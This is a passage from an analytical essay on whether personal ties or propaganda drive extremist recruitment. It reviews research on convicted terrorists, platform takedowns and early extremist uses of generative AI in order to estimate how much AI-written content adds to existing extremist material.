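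People without local extremist friends were not always alone. Jensen and colleagues did not count contacts abroad, and nearly 60% of the home plotters were in touch with an informant or undercover officer. One of them, Christopher Cornell, had no friends or relatives in the movement. He wanted to go to Syria and was looking online for people to go with when an FBI informant contacted him. According to court filings, he told the informant that an attack in the United States would not be justified under Islamic teaching. The informant allegedly replied with an invented story about an ISIS leader who had blessed such attacks, and Cornell then began to plan one.

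### What a friend can do that a video can't

Recruitment often begins with companionship. Sageman's subjects were lonely before they became extremists, and a 2021 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues cites two experiments in which social exclusion made people more willing to join a radical group and act violently for it. Friendship then builds trust. A stranger's claim about a distant war is fairly easy to dismiss, but the same claim is harder to dismiss when it comes from a roommate who has been right about other things and has nothing obvious to gain.

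Shared identity builds on that trust. As the men in Sageman's apartments grew more devout, they drifted away from their families and childhood friends. They came to depend more on one another, which strengthened their loyalty and in turn their faith. Figures from the 2021 review fit this account. Identifying with one's own group barely correlates with radical attitudes (r = 0.07) but correlates noticeably with radical intentions (0.25). Identity fusion, a feeling of being at one with the group, correlates more strongly with intentions (0.52), though that figure comes from only three samples with 650 people. Belonging may have more to do with willingness to act than with opinion. It is also possible that being willing to fight for a group leads people to say they feel at one with it.

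Once some friends in a group have decided to join, the others face pressure to follow, because anyone who holds back risks losing the people he lives with. There is a little experimental evidence of peer influence. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe a study in which contact with peers affected whether participants chose radical or non-radical solutions to a political problem. Choosing a radical solution depended on whether participants already saw radical action as legitimate, so their peers did not create that belief from nothing.

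Personal ties also help with the practical obstacles to joining. Clandestine groups have to worry about informers, and a member who vouches for his cousin partly eases that worry. Sageman found that recruits usually reached a training camp through an acquaintance on the edge of their circle of friends, often someone they had met by chance, and that senior al-Qaeda officers assessed them at the end of training before inviting them to join. In the American ISIS cases, 30% of the would-be travelers knew someone experienced in getting fighters abroad, compared with none of those who plotted attacks at home.

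Before someone joins a group, propaganda can make its cause look admired and give a lonely viewer a sense of belonging, but careful groups don't admit strangers just because they have watched the group's videos.

### Peers and media in the same review

The 2021 review is the obvious place to look for a direct contest between ties and content, because Wolfowicz and colleagues estimated both in the same way. These are the figures from their main results:

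| Factor | Outcome | r | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar peers | Radical attitudes | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.43 | 3 |
| Radical media | Radical attitudes | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 5 |
| Deviant peers | Radical attitudes | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 12 |
| Online contact with extremists | Radical behavior | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 2 |
| Deviant peers | Radical behavior | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.46 | 4 |
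| Radical family | Radical behavior | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.32 | 2 |

Radical media's correlation with radical attitudes falls between those of the two peer measures. "Similar peers" has the highest correlation, but it measures the proportion of a person's friends who share their background, and these friends need not be extremists. Its estimate also falls from 0.31 to 0.22 without one study of just 114 people. "Deviant peers" is closer to the measure needed for Premise 2 and has the lowest correlation of the three, but it covers friends involved in ordinary delinquency as well as political extremism.

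The link with peers looks stronger for behavior, at 0.30, but removing one study lowers the estimate to 0.18. (The review's text gives the drop as 0.16, which would imply a starting value of 0.34, but the main results and the sensitivity analysis both give 0.30.) The 2021 review has no estimate for radical media and behavior, but the same team's 2022 estimate for passive exposure is 0.23, between the two values for peers.

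These correlations do not show whether social ties or content has more influence. The correlation with attitudes is slightly higher for content than for deviant peers, but the estimates come from different studies, their intervals overlap, and nearly all the studies questioned people only once.

Selection affects friendships as well as reading, because people with extreme views look for friends who share them and may lose friends who don't. Friends also tend to live in the same neighborhoods and have the same grievances, so they might have radicalized without influencing each other. People's own beliefs probably also influence what they say in surveys about their friends' beliefs.

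Family ties avoid part of this problem because people don't choose their siblings. In *Is radicalization a family issue?* (2022), Zych and Nasaescu pooled 33 studies with 148,081 people and found that having extremist relatives correlated with radicalization at 0.26. The correlation was 0.27 for parents teaching bias and mistrust toward other cultures, and 0.11 for family conflict. Higher family income and status, larger family size and stronger family commitment were protective, but their correlations were tiny, between −0.03 and −0.06.

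Relatives share a home, an income, experiences of discrimination and often a television, so similar views within a family may not result from relatives influencing one another. Zych and Nasaescu could not separate causes from mere correlates, and they rated the overall risk of bias as mostly high. The result on parents' teaching also shows that comparing the influence of ties with that of content can be artificial, because what those parents pass on through a family tie is partly a message about other groups.

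### The better evidence for ties

The case for Premise 2 rests more on timing and clustering than on the size of correlations. If a friendship began before either friend held extreme views, neither can have chosen the other for those views. In Sageman's histories, the friendship often came first. In the American study, 29 of the 135 would-be travelers had such a friend in their network, but none of the home plotters did.

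Clustering is harder to explain by content alone. Anyone in Germany with an internet connection could find ISIS propaganda, yet most of the 99 fighters came through one network. If videos had been enough, the fighters would probably have been spread out more like the audience. Local conditions could produce some clustering without recruitment by friends, but they would not explain why the fighters had so many personal connections to one another.

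Sageman also argued that a movement's growth depends on people having access to it. He told the commission that anger at American policy could enlarge the pool of potential recruits, but that each of them would still have to find a link to the movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 10,000 sympathizers, 500 of them know someone who could bring them in, and 2% of those 500 join. The group gets 10 recruits. If new propaganda doubles the number of sympathizers but none of the newcomers knows a member, the group still gets 10. If the newcomers are as well connected as the old sympathizers, it gets 20.

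The second case is more worrying. Sageman expected slow growth from isolated individuals and "explosive" growth from clusters of close friends, since each new member can bring in others. A shortage of contacts can therefore limit the effect of propaganda, but propaganda that reaches a well-connected circle could have a larger effect than the size of its audience suggests. Sageman also thought content mattered, and in the same testimony he called anti-Western hate speech a necessary condition for the jihad.

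Bryant Neal Vinas, an American who joined al-Qaeda, illustrates how propaganda and personal ties can work together. By one account that Tucker cites, al-Qaeda videos prompted his conversion to Islam in 2004. He then went to a mosque that members of an extremist group were known to attend, and later a friend in Pakistan helped him reach al-Qaeda. He might not have got there without both the videos and the friend, so it makes little sense to attribute his recruitment to just one of them.

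All of this applies best to people who want to join an organization. Someone who intends to attack alone doesn't need anybody's permission, so having few contacts is much less of an obstacle. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for lone attackers, for whom online material is also most likely to substitute for a group.

### Are online friends ties or content?

Researchers have not settled how much personal ties drive recruitment. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that social learning theorists treat media as a form of association, much like time spent with a deviant friend. On that view, there is almost no distinction between media and personal influence. Sageman's distinction between websites that people only look at and forums where they talk is more useful here, although he had little evidence for his claim that radicalization shifted from face-to-face contact to the internet around 2004.

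Online contact can sensibly be counted as a social tie, rather than as content, when someone responds to the person individually. A man who reads a forum without posting is consuming content. If a member starts writing to him privately, remembers what he said last week and expects him to do something about it, he has a tie, even if they never meet. Many cases fall in between, such as a popular channel whose host occasionally answers a follower.

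Online ties can provide approval, a shared identity and pressure. They are less useful for vetting and access because neither side can be sure who the other is. In many of the American cases, the new online friend worked for the government. Cornell's conversations nonetheless seem to have changed what he was prepared to do, so a contact can influence someone without being an old friend or even being sincere.

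Whether online acquaintances count as ties or as content affects the argument that the marginal harm is small. If they count as ties, the 0.31 correlation between contact with extremists online and radical behavior fits Premise 2, but ties are then no longer scarce in the way that trusted cousins and camp recruiters are. If they count as content, the same correlation counts against Premise 1. An estimate of harm can use either definition, as long as it uses the same one throughout. If online acquaintances are counted as ties to explain why propaganda is weak, they also belong among the things new technology could supply.

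## What the case files of convicted terrorists show about online and offline radicalization

If social ties are the main route into violence, few people should become violent through the internet alone. Surveys are a poor test of this because hardly any respondents have taken part in terrorism. Several research teams have instead studied the case files of convicted terrorists, recording what each person had done online and which other extremists they knew.

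The phrase "radicalized online" is ambiguous in much of this research because it covers both people who only consumed content and people who had online ties to other extremists. The case files are more informative about whether people had offline contacts than about whether they had any contacts at all.

### Online and offline together

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) covers 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in British courts or died carrying out an attack in the UK between 1990 and 2014. Two coders worked mainly from news reports and court documents. The study excludes Irish republicans because the press rarely mentioned what they did online. About half the convictions concerned a planned attack, and the rest support such as fundraising or distributing propaganda.

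In 61% of cases, there was evidence of online activity related to the person's radicalization or plans. Just over half had learned something online about what they intended to do, and the figure was 76% for cases from 2012 onward. At least 30% had looked at extremist ideological material, and 29% had communicated online with other radicals.

Only 14% had apparently decided on violence after seeing something online. One of them was Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010. She told police that a YouTube video of the jihadist preacher Abdullah Azzam had convinced her that women also had a duty to fight. For most of the 14%, Gill and colleagues could not tell whether the decisive video was the first they had seen or the latest of many.

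Cases that happened entirely online were rare. The odds of having dealt with other extremists in person were 4.4 times as high for people who had learned online as for those who had not. Gill and colleagues concluded that dividing radicalization into online and offline may be a "false dichotomy".

Whittaker (2021), in *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, reached the same conclusion from the cases of 231 people who had acted for Islamic State since 2012, using mostly court documents. Almost half had traveled to join the group or tried to, and 29% had plotted an attack. He found that 92% had used the internet to contact other supporters or to learn and plan, which is less surprising given that about nine in ten American adults use the internet. More than four in five had been in touch with other supporters online, and 18% cited something they had seen online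 as a motive. People with an online network had about seven times the odds of also having an offline one.

These odds ratios are probably too high, because both studies counted missing information as a "no". News reports seldom list the things a terrorist did not do, so coders had little choice. But this makes well-documented people appear active in more ways than poorly documented ones. Suppose that, of 200 terrorists, 60% have online contacts and 60% have offline contacts, with no relationship between the two. For half of the terrorists, the sources record every contact, and for the other half only a quarter. The odds of having a recorded offline contact would be 2.5 times as high for people with a recorded online contact as for those without one. Both studies found larger ratios, so the link may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

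Whittaker also counted undercover agents as fellow supporters. This makes sense in a study of what terrorists believed they were doing, but it inflates the number of terrorists with offline ties. Emmanuel Lutchman, who plotted to attack a bar in Rochester, New York, on New Year's Eve 2015, took directions online from a man in Syria and planned the attack in meetings with three undercover agents. He therefore counts as active both online and offline, although the people he is described as meeting all worked for the government.

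Herath and Whittaker, in *Online Radicalisation* (2023), used the same 231 cases to replace the two categories with four. They fed 34 behaviors into a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar profiles, and described four pathways:

- Integrated: extensive contact with other supporters both online and offline, usually as part of a group plot.
- Encouraged: more activity online, at the expense of offline activity.
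- Isolated: little interaction with other supporters in either setting.
- Enclosed: more contact offline, though with some planning on the internet.

They present these pathways as simplified types, not natural kinds, and the initial groupings they built on were only moderately distinct. The isolated pathway is the most important for Premise 2 because it should include anyone whom content radicalized without the influence of other people. But it would also include anyone whose friends the sources failed to mention.

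In *Rethinking Online Radicalization*, Whittaker (2022) goes further and argues that the concept of online radicalization is redundant. People carry their phones everywhere, and notifications keep them partly connected even when they are not using the internet. Some of the American cells held viewing parties where members watched Islamic State videos together, and it would be odd to classify those gatherings as either online or offline.

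This is a good objection to sorting people by whether they radicalized online or offline. It is less of a problem for estimating the effect of content, which requires separating the influence of the message from the influence of other people. Both are present at a viewing party, but a researcher can still ask whether the video would have had the same effect on someone watching alone.

### The British prison reports

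The best evidence that radicalization has moved online comes from confidential files. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) uses risk assessments that psychologists and probation officers wrote about nearly all the extremist offenders assessed in England and Wales between October 2010 and December 2021. The assessors could see restricted information, and in 81% of cases the offender was interviewed. The analysis covered 437 people who already held extremist views when they entered prison. Of these, 108 had radicalized mainly online, 125 mainly offline and 204 through both.

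The internet played some part in radicalizing 8% of offenders sentenced before 2007, 41% of those sentenced in 2007–09 and 92% of those sentenced in 2019–21. Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, in *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning* (2025), report that 59% of the 2019–21 group had radicalized mainly or wholly online. Sageman's 2008 claim that the internet had already replaced face-to-face radicalization was therefore premature for Britain, but it describes the 2019–21 group fairly well.

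The 2019–21 group has only 64 people, so 59% is about 38 people. Kenyon and colleagues wonder whether pandemic lockdowns raised the figure, but the effect can't have been large. If arrest and trial took six months, only 11 of the 64 could have committed their offenses after the first lockdown began. Even if all 11 radicalized online, the online share among the other 53 would still be about half.

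The coding rules probably matter more. If a report described online activity but did not mention meetings with other extremists, the person went into the online group. Report writers had also become more alert to the internet over the years. Both would exaggerate the shift, whereas counting undercover agents as associates exaggerates offline ties in the American data. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of findings may therefore come from the coding. The findings also cover different periods. In the British prison data, the mixed pathway was the most common one for people sentenced between 2013 and 2018, which fits what Gill and colleagues found in cases up to 2014.

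The three British groups differed in much more than where they had radicalized:

| | Mainly online | Both | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 108 | 204 | 125 |
| No offline ties to other extremists around the time of the offense | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Offense took place entirely online | 57% | 22% | 6% |
| Planned or carried out an attack | 16% | 32% | 51% |
| Strong signs of mental health problems, neurodivergence or personality disorder | 42% | 13% | 7% |

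Most of the online group had committed non-violent offenses, typically sharing terrorist material or encouraging others. Of the 137 attackers whose plots Kenyon and colleagues compared, 17 (12%) had radicalized mainly online. Most recently convicted extremists can therefore have radicalized online even if most attackers did not. But the researchers do not break down the attackers by year, and the online share among them may also have been rising.

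Also, most people who radicalized online did not do so alone. In the later analysis by Schumann and colleagues, 97 people had radicalized mainly online and had a rating for their ability to cause harm. Of those, 80 had talked to other extremists online or had produced or shared propaganda. The other 17 (18%) appeared only to have looked at material. Some of the 80 may have posted without getting a reply, so the number who radicalized alone could be somewhat higher. These files are still mostly compatible with Premise 2 if online contacts count as ties. If only offline contacts count, the premise no longer fits recent British offenders, though it still fits the attackers.

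### Lower engagement, intent and capability

The prison assessments rate each offender on three dimensions at the time of the offense. Engagement is involvement in and identification with an extremist group or cause. Intent is readiness to use violence or other illegal means to further it, and capability is the ability to cause serious harm. People who had radicalized online had the lowest ratings on all three. Those who had radicalized through both online and offline influences had the highest engagement and intent, while those who had radicalized offline had the highest capability. The mixed group was also the most likely to receive a further conviction under terrorism law (10%, compared with 3% for the online group and 2% for the offline group), though some people had had much less time to reoffend than others.

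Part of the link between offline associates and greater commitment is built into the ratings, so these results support Premise 2 less strongly than they appear to. When assessors rate engagement, they consider, among other things, whether a person has friends or relatives who support extremism and whether the person is under a group's influence. When they rate capability, the factors include access to networks. A person without offline associates will therefore tend to get lower ratings on both, almost by definition.

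The intent rating is less circular because it depends on attitudes such as dehumanizing the enemy and believing that violence is justified. The online group scored lowest on it too. But assessors knew what each person had done, and few would give someone convicted of sharing videos the same rating for violent intent as someone convicted of building a bomb, even if their attitudes were identical.

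Growth in the proportion of offenders who follow the online pathway doesn't show that the threat of serious harm is starting to diminish, though Kenyon and colleagues suggest it may be a sign of this. Suppose the courts convict 20 committed attackers and 10 people who share propaganda in one period, then 20 attackers and 40 sharers in the next. The average offender would be less dangerous in the second period, but the public would be no safer because the number of attackers hadn't changed.

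### Success and deaths

Hamid and Ariza, in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022), studied only jihadist attackers and plotters, 439 people involved in 245 completed or foiled attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and the start of 2021. Using court records, official statements, press investigations and 40 interviews, they judged that 54% had radicalized mostly offline and 18% mostly online. Another 2%, eight people, had radicalized through propaganda without any known social contact. The rest had radicalized in both settings or were impossible to classify.

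Hamid and Ariza's best-known finding is that people who radicalized offline were three times as successful at completing attacks as those who radicalized online. The figure compares the ratio of people who completed attacks to people who were foiled, which was 68 to 170 for the offline group and 9 to 68 for the online group. The completion rates were 29% and 12%, so the offline rate was about two and a half times the online rate. The offline attackers killed 370 people and the online attackers killed seven. Hamid and Ariza describe the offline group as 18 times more lethal, which is roughly the difference in deaths per person when people whose plots failed are included. Among those who completed an attack, the difference is about sevenfold. A few very large attacks, such as those in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016, heavily influence that figure.

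All eight people with no known contacts completed their attacks, though they killed nobody. Adding them to the online group raises its completion rate from 12% to 20%, and the remaining gap with the offline group's 29% could be due to chance. Hamid and Ariza put people in this category only when the authorities had publicly described them that way. Officials may say more about a person's radicalization after an attack than after a foiled plot, which could inflate the category's completion rate. Eight people are too few to show that solitary consumers of propaganda are especially dangerous. But they come closest in this dataset to radicalizing through content alone, and they do not fit the generalization that people radicalized online fail to complete their attacks.

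In the British prison data, attackers who had radicalized offline completed 58% of their plots, compared with 18% (three of 17) for those who had radicalized online. The comparison is not quite fair, because more than a quarter of the offline plots, but none of the online ones, involved vandalism or unarmed assault, which need little preparation.

Police attention probably explains some of the online group's failures. In Britain, the police or security services stopped all of the group's foiled plots, and its members were the most likely to announce their plans online. In the American data, people with an online network had about a third the odds of success of people without one. Heather Coffman, who tried to help people travel to Syria, used a Facebook profile picture that praised jihadist fighters. The FBI learned of her and sent an undercover agent to talk to her.

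Whittaker notes that Americans who successfully reached Syria often had no court case, and court documents were his richest source. Their online activity was therefore less likely to be on record, and he coded anything unrecorded as absent. This alone would make success look more common among people who stayed offline.

Police attention also does not fully explain why people radicalized online completed a smaller share of their attacks. In Hamid and Ariza's data, those radicalized offline were 1.5 times as likely to have been known to the police or under surveillance, yet they completed more of theirs. Offline contacts may have given them practical help. But to the extent that online plotters failed because police could monitor their conversations, their failures are not evidence that the material they had seen was weak.

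### Ideological and tactical material

All of these studies ask where people radicalized. Schumann and colleagues asked what they had used the internet for. From the British prison files they selected 377 people with some recorded online activity, of whom 109 had planned or committed an attack. They found three patterns of use:

- Active users had talked to other extremists online or had created or shared propaganda, and most had also read about extremist ideology. This was by far the largest group, with 275 people.
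- Another 67 people had only looked at ideological material.
- A further 33 had looked up tactical information, meaning information about targets or methods of attack. Most of them had looked at ideological material as well.

Among the tactical learners, 86% had planned or committed an attack, compared with 30% of people who had looked only at ideology and 21% of active users. Yet the three groups differed only slightly in their engagement with extremism and in the extremist mindset that the intent rating measures, and these differences were not statistically significant.

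On capability, however, tactical learners scored 0.8 of a step higher than active users on a five-step scale, but not significantly higher than people who had looked only at ideology. When the researchers analyzed people who had radicalized online separately from those with mixed influences, the difference from active users was no longer significant in either group. The online analysis included only three tactical learners, so it had little chance of detecting a difference.

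The study is useful for estimating harm from AI because it separates ideological material from tactical information, which are usually grouped together as "extremist use of the internet". The first could contribute to motivational uplift and the second to operational uplift. Among these offenders, the type of internet use associated with attacks was tactical, and it was not associated with stronger commitment. Citing the 86% figure as evidence of the power of propaganda would confuse operational uplift with motivational uplift.

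However, the study can't show that ideological material has no effect on motivation, because everyone in it was already an extremist offender, and assessors had rated about half as highly engaged. Height does little to predict who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but it strongly affects who becomes one. Similarly, propaganda could help turn people into extremists without explaining the differences among existing extremists.

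The 86% also doesn't mean that tactical information causes attacks. A person who has already decided to attack will look for a target and a method. This search is also part of planning, and the researchers counted anyone convicted of preparing an attack as an attacker. The same internet searches could therefore both put someone in the tactical group and help establish that they had planned an attack.

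Another 48 people had looked up tactical information but were classed as active users because they had also talked to extremists or shared propaganda. Schumann and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 were attackers, so the attack rate among all 81 tactical learners could be anywhere from about 35%, if none were, to about 94%, if all were. Even the lowest figure is slightly higher than the rate for people who had looked only at ideology.

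### What the files leave out

Like Sageman's biographies, every dataset here includes only people who became terrorists, which researchers call selecting on the outcome. About 160 people in Whittaker's data, or 70%, had looked at ideological content online. If 100,000 Americans had seen such content, about one viewer in 600 ended up in his dataset, but if two million had, it was about one in 12,000. The files can't show which ratio is closer to the truth, or how often otherwise similar people who never saw the content became terrorists. Whittaker acknowledges that he has no control group.

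The files also omit terrorists who were never identified, and the British prison assessments omit attackers who died during their attacks, including suicide bombers. People who left a trail online were easier to catch, so they may be overrepresented. A careful person who read propaganda alone and told nobody would not appear in any of these datasets, whether they eventually lost interest or are still planning an attack.

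What the police choose to prosecute also affects the results. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 made it an offense to spread terrorist publications, so people began to enter the files for things they had posted. Suppose 1,000 people share propaganda and 1,000 only read it, and five in each group plan an attack. If the police catch all ten and also prosecute 95 other sharers for sharing, 5% of the sharers in the files and 100% of the readers will have planned an attack, although the two groups were equally dangerous. The real distortion will be smaller because British law also punishes possession of some material, but it could explain part of the low attack rate among active users.

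The same change makes radicalization itself look more online. Over the whole period, 25% of the people in Kenyon and colleagues' study had radicalized mainly online. Without those whose offenses took place entirely online, the share would be about 14%. The study does not give the figures needed to repeat this calculation for 2019–21, when the online share was highest, at 59%, but excluding the same group would probably lower that share considerably.

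Finally, classifying someone as radicalized "mainly online" takes judgment. Whittaker's four coders agreed reasonably well on whether particular behaviors were present, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but judging which influence mattered most is harder. Hamid and Ariza note that an American study of 226 people who had planned or completed attacks classified 52% as having radicalized online, almost three times their own figure, and they could not explain the difference. The American study included other ideologies and covered only one country, but the gap is so large that an estimate using either percentage needs a wide margin of error.

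All of these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The British prison reports run to December 2021, and the other datasets end earlier. Hamid and Ariza found that 38% of the minors in their data had radicalized mostly online, compared with 15% of the adults, which suggests the online share was likely to keep growing. Schumann and colleagues recommend repeating their analysis with people convicted more recently, since offenders' use of the internet may have changed again.

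## What more extremist content adds when much already exists

Few people would dispute Premise 3, that extremist material is already abundant. TRENDS's *AI-Driven Influence Operations* reports that, at its peak, Islamic State could post 40,000 tweets in a day through its own app. No follower could have read them all, so a new item is likely to displace something a follower would otherwise have read. It makes a difference only if it reaches someone whom existing material would not have reached, or moves a reader further toward extremism than existing material would have.

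Suppose 1,000 people read an AI-written extremist pamphlet. Without AI, 900 of them would have read a human-written one and the other 100 would have read nothing extremist. If the two pamphlets are equally effective, AI has added the effect of 100 readers, not 1,000. If the AI pamphlet is 10% more effective, it adds the effect of 200 readers of the human-written one, with 110 coming from the 100 new readers and 90 from the stronger effect on the other 900. If it is 10% less effective, the loss among the 900 cancels the gain among the 100. When most readers would have read similar material anyway, a slight difference in effectiveness can matter about as much as the new readers do.

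Someone who looks for jihadist or neo-Nazi propaganda in English can find more than they could ever read, but people who never look may see almost none of it, however much exists. Distribution limits their exposure, and a model that writes pamphlets faster does not by itself put those pamphlets in anyone's feed.

### Five ways AI could change the supply

People most often mention the increase in volume, which is also the change most likely to just replace extremist content they would otherwise have seen. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism, and had a bot post tens of thousands of new messages there. Baele reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook chapter, that users took a long time to understand why the board had suddenly become so popular. But these users were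 already reading racist posts, and without the bot they would have read other people's. Extra volume adds exposure mainly where there would otherwise be little to see, such as on a new channel or a dying forum. Baele and Brace call adding posts in such places "platform boosting" and think a forum that looks busy could attract real people.

Better content can radicalize its existing audience further, and viewers may share a good video with friends who weren't looking for it. AI adds neither effect if it only brings amateur material up to the standard of existing professional propaganda, which the same viewers could have watched instead. Islamic State was publishing illustrated magazines and videos long before generative AI, so a supporter with an image generator has a fairly high standard to beat.

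Translation increases exposure to extremist material among people who would read it but don't know the language. In 2014 and 2015, Islamic State depended on translators and on members who spoke the right languages. An analyst in ISD's *How extremists may potentially use AI to further reach, recruitment* considers AI tools often better than Google Translate because they can write in a more idiomatic and casual style. English and French speakers would mostly read a new translation in place of other material, but for speakers of a language that no volunteer translator covered, it may be the first version they can read.

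Personalization could increase exposure by targeting people who would never have searched for the material, and it could make each message more effective. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, expect Islamic State to try it, and they cite studies in which AI-tailored political messages worked. But a tailored message can work for reasons other than its tailoring, so it should be compared with a good message sent to everyone. Al-Qaeda was already adapting its propaganda to local grievances decades ago. Tailoring to an individual requires personal data and a way to deliver the message, unless the person supplies the data by talking to a chatbot, which is a different kind of exposure.

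AI might also help material survive moderation, because newly generated material isn't a copy of something platforms already know about. Facebook said in 2017 that it removed 83% of later copies of known terrorist material within an hour of upload. New material adds exposure if it stays up where people come across it by accident, but not if equally visible human-made material gets through anyway. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, thinks it unlikely that moderators are keeping large amounts of AI-made terrorist content offline while struggling to stop other terrorist content. If he is right, moderation is not much of an obstacle for AI to overcome.

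### What happened when platforms cut the supply

Researchers have studied how audiences respond to several sudden decreases in extremist material, because platforms sometimes remove many accounts at once, but they have not yet measured the effect of a sudden increase. If followers could easily find substitutes, these takedowns should have had little effect.

Twitter says it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and December 2017. *Disrupting Daesh* tracked 722 accounts supporting Islamic State in early 2017. Twitter suspended about 65% of them before they were 70 days old, and more than a quarter within five days. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 for similar accounts in 2014. Islamic State was losing territory by then, which may have reduced its following even without the suspensions. But accounts supporting other jihadist groups,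 which Twitter suspended much less often, typically had 13 times as many followers as the Islamic State accounts.

The propaganda remained available. On 3 April 2017, 153 accounts, nearly all run by supporters, sent 842 tweets linking to that day's new material. Only 35% of the accounts survived the following day, but supporters had already created a similar number of new ones to promote the next batch. The tweets linked to dozens of other websites, and about 30% of the links the researchers sampled between February and April still worked on 12 April. Most supporters who wanted a community moved to Telegram, a messaging app with fewer users and higher barriers to entry. The researchers thought this would expose fewer people to the propaganda but might leave a more committed group.

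In November 2019, Telegram and Europol, the European Union's police agency, disrupted that network too. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, which draws on 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups, reports that posting fell drastically and had not recovered by the time of writing. A similar operation in 2018 had only a modest effect. Islamic State still released a handful of statements after the 2019 operation, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. CREST's data record what supporters published but not how many people read it.

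Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, come closest to measuring displacement directly, because they had data on what people viewed. They studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. Their sample was 26,359 people who had viewed or engaged with the removed members' posts. Because the removals happened at different times, Thomas and Wahedi could compare people whose organization had just lost its core members with people whose organization had not yet lost them.

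Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw about 10% fewer. Views of hateful content from people Facebook had not removed also fell, so the missing posts of those it had removed don't explain the whole drop. If the audience had been replacing what it lost, views of this other content should have risen. They did rise at first among the people who had viewed the organizations' content most, but within two months this group was also seeing less hateful content than it would have without the removals.

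Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and could observe only Facebook. Users viewed less content of every kind after the removals, which could mean some had started spending time on another site. Such a shift can't fully explain the drop in hateful content viewed, because hateful content also fell as a share of what the less engaged users saw. The study measured hateful content in general, most of which probably did not promote violence.

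Studies that look beyond a single platform give mixed results. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its American users moved to similar sites, and their total activity on fringe platforms did not fall. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to remain active on its rival Gettr than people who could still use both. But one neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers had attracted only about 1,000 to its new platform when analysts described the move in ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*, though more may have followed later. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to influencers across the web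 fell after they were deplatformed.

Committed followers often find a substitute, while casual ones often don't bother. Islamic State lost much of its Twitter audience even though its videos and magazines were still easy to find online. This counts against a simple version of Premise 3, because people may not see material even when it is abundant and easy to reach. But it also limits what AI can add by producing more, since Islamic State had plenty of material but too few ways to get it to people.

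These results don't show that adding content has as much effect as removing it. A takedown removes leaders, follower lists and group chats along with the content, so some of its effect comes from breaking social ties. Additional content may also have less effect when much already exists, in which case removing most of it could change more than doubling it would.

### AI-written and human-written propaganda

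How much AI adds also depends on whether its propaganda is better than what it replaces. In the survey reported in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025), academics attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group slightly more often than genuine ones. The researchers produced the fakes by further training GPT-3 on genuine extremist writing. They also had it imitate posts from "incel" forums, where men who call themselves involuntarily celibate often express hatred of women, and surveyed academics who study incel language.

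In a second task, the academics knew that some of the texts were synthetic, but they did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

CREST describes much of the model's raw output as "junk". Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon corrected mistakes such as geographical inconsistencies, and longer passages needed more correction. Newer models make far fewer such errors, and ordinary readers also have trouble identifying their text. In an experiment for *When Detection Fails* (2025), 250 people tried to identify text from models with similar extra training and were right 54% of the time.

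CREST calls the expert results "worrying", but they are somewhat reassuring where AI content displaces existing material. If a specialist can't tell an imitation from a real Islamic State paragraph, a reader of the imitation has seen much the same thing as a reader of the original. The AI version is then a good substitute, but not necessarily more persuasive.

An experiment on Russian propaganda did measure persuasion. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a Russian-backed website whose range of topics nearly doubled after it began using AI to produce its articles. Researchers randomly assigned 880 American adults to read the site's articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, published either before or after the change. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible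 they found the site.

This was state propaganda, not material from a violent group, and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the articles were equally persuasive. With two groups of 440, the margin of error on g would be about 0.13. The exposure experiments found an average effect of only 0.08, so a study of this size could not detect a 10% difference in how effective a pamphlet is. AI probably let the website broaden its coverage without making its articles much better or much worse.

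### How extremists have used AI so far

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI around 2023, according to Broekaert and Clarke. They made images, chants and translations. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Context's *Pro-Islamic State AI-generated video follows Moscow attack* quotes an analyst who called the bulletin "average" as propaganda. A supporter of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan made similar bulletins that May, but Wells found that AI-generated bulletins did not become an established method.

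AI imagery is more common on the far right. Supporters have used it in anti-immigrant campaigns in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. But Wells cites an analysis that found AI content in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

Wells found little evidence of a significant surge in terrorist material online, of new audiences, or of AI propaganda having more appeal. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had increased audiences, recruitment or violence, and Baele describes extremists' use of AI as "sporadic and disjointed". Because readers are bad at recognizing AI text, all these researchers may have underestimated how many posts AI helped to write. But a large rise in the total amount of material should be noticeable whoever wrote it. If AI is writing many of the posts without increasing the total, it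 is displacing posts that people would have written themselves.

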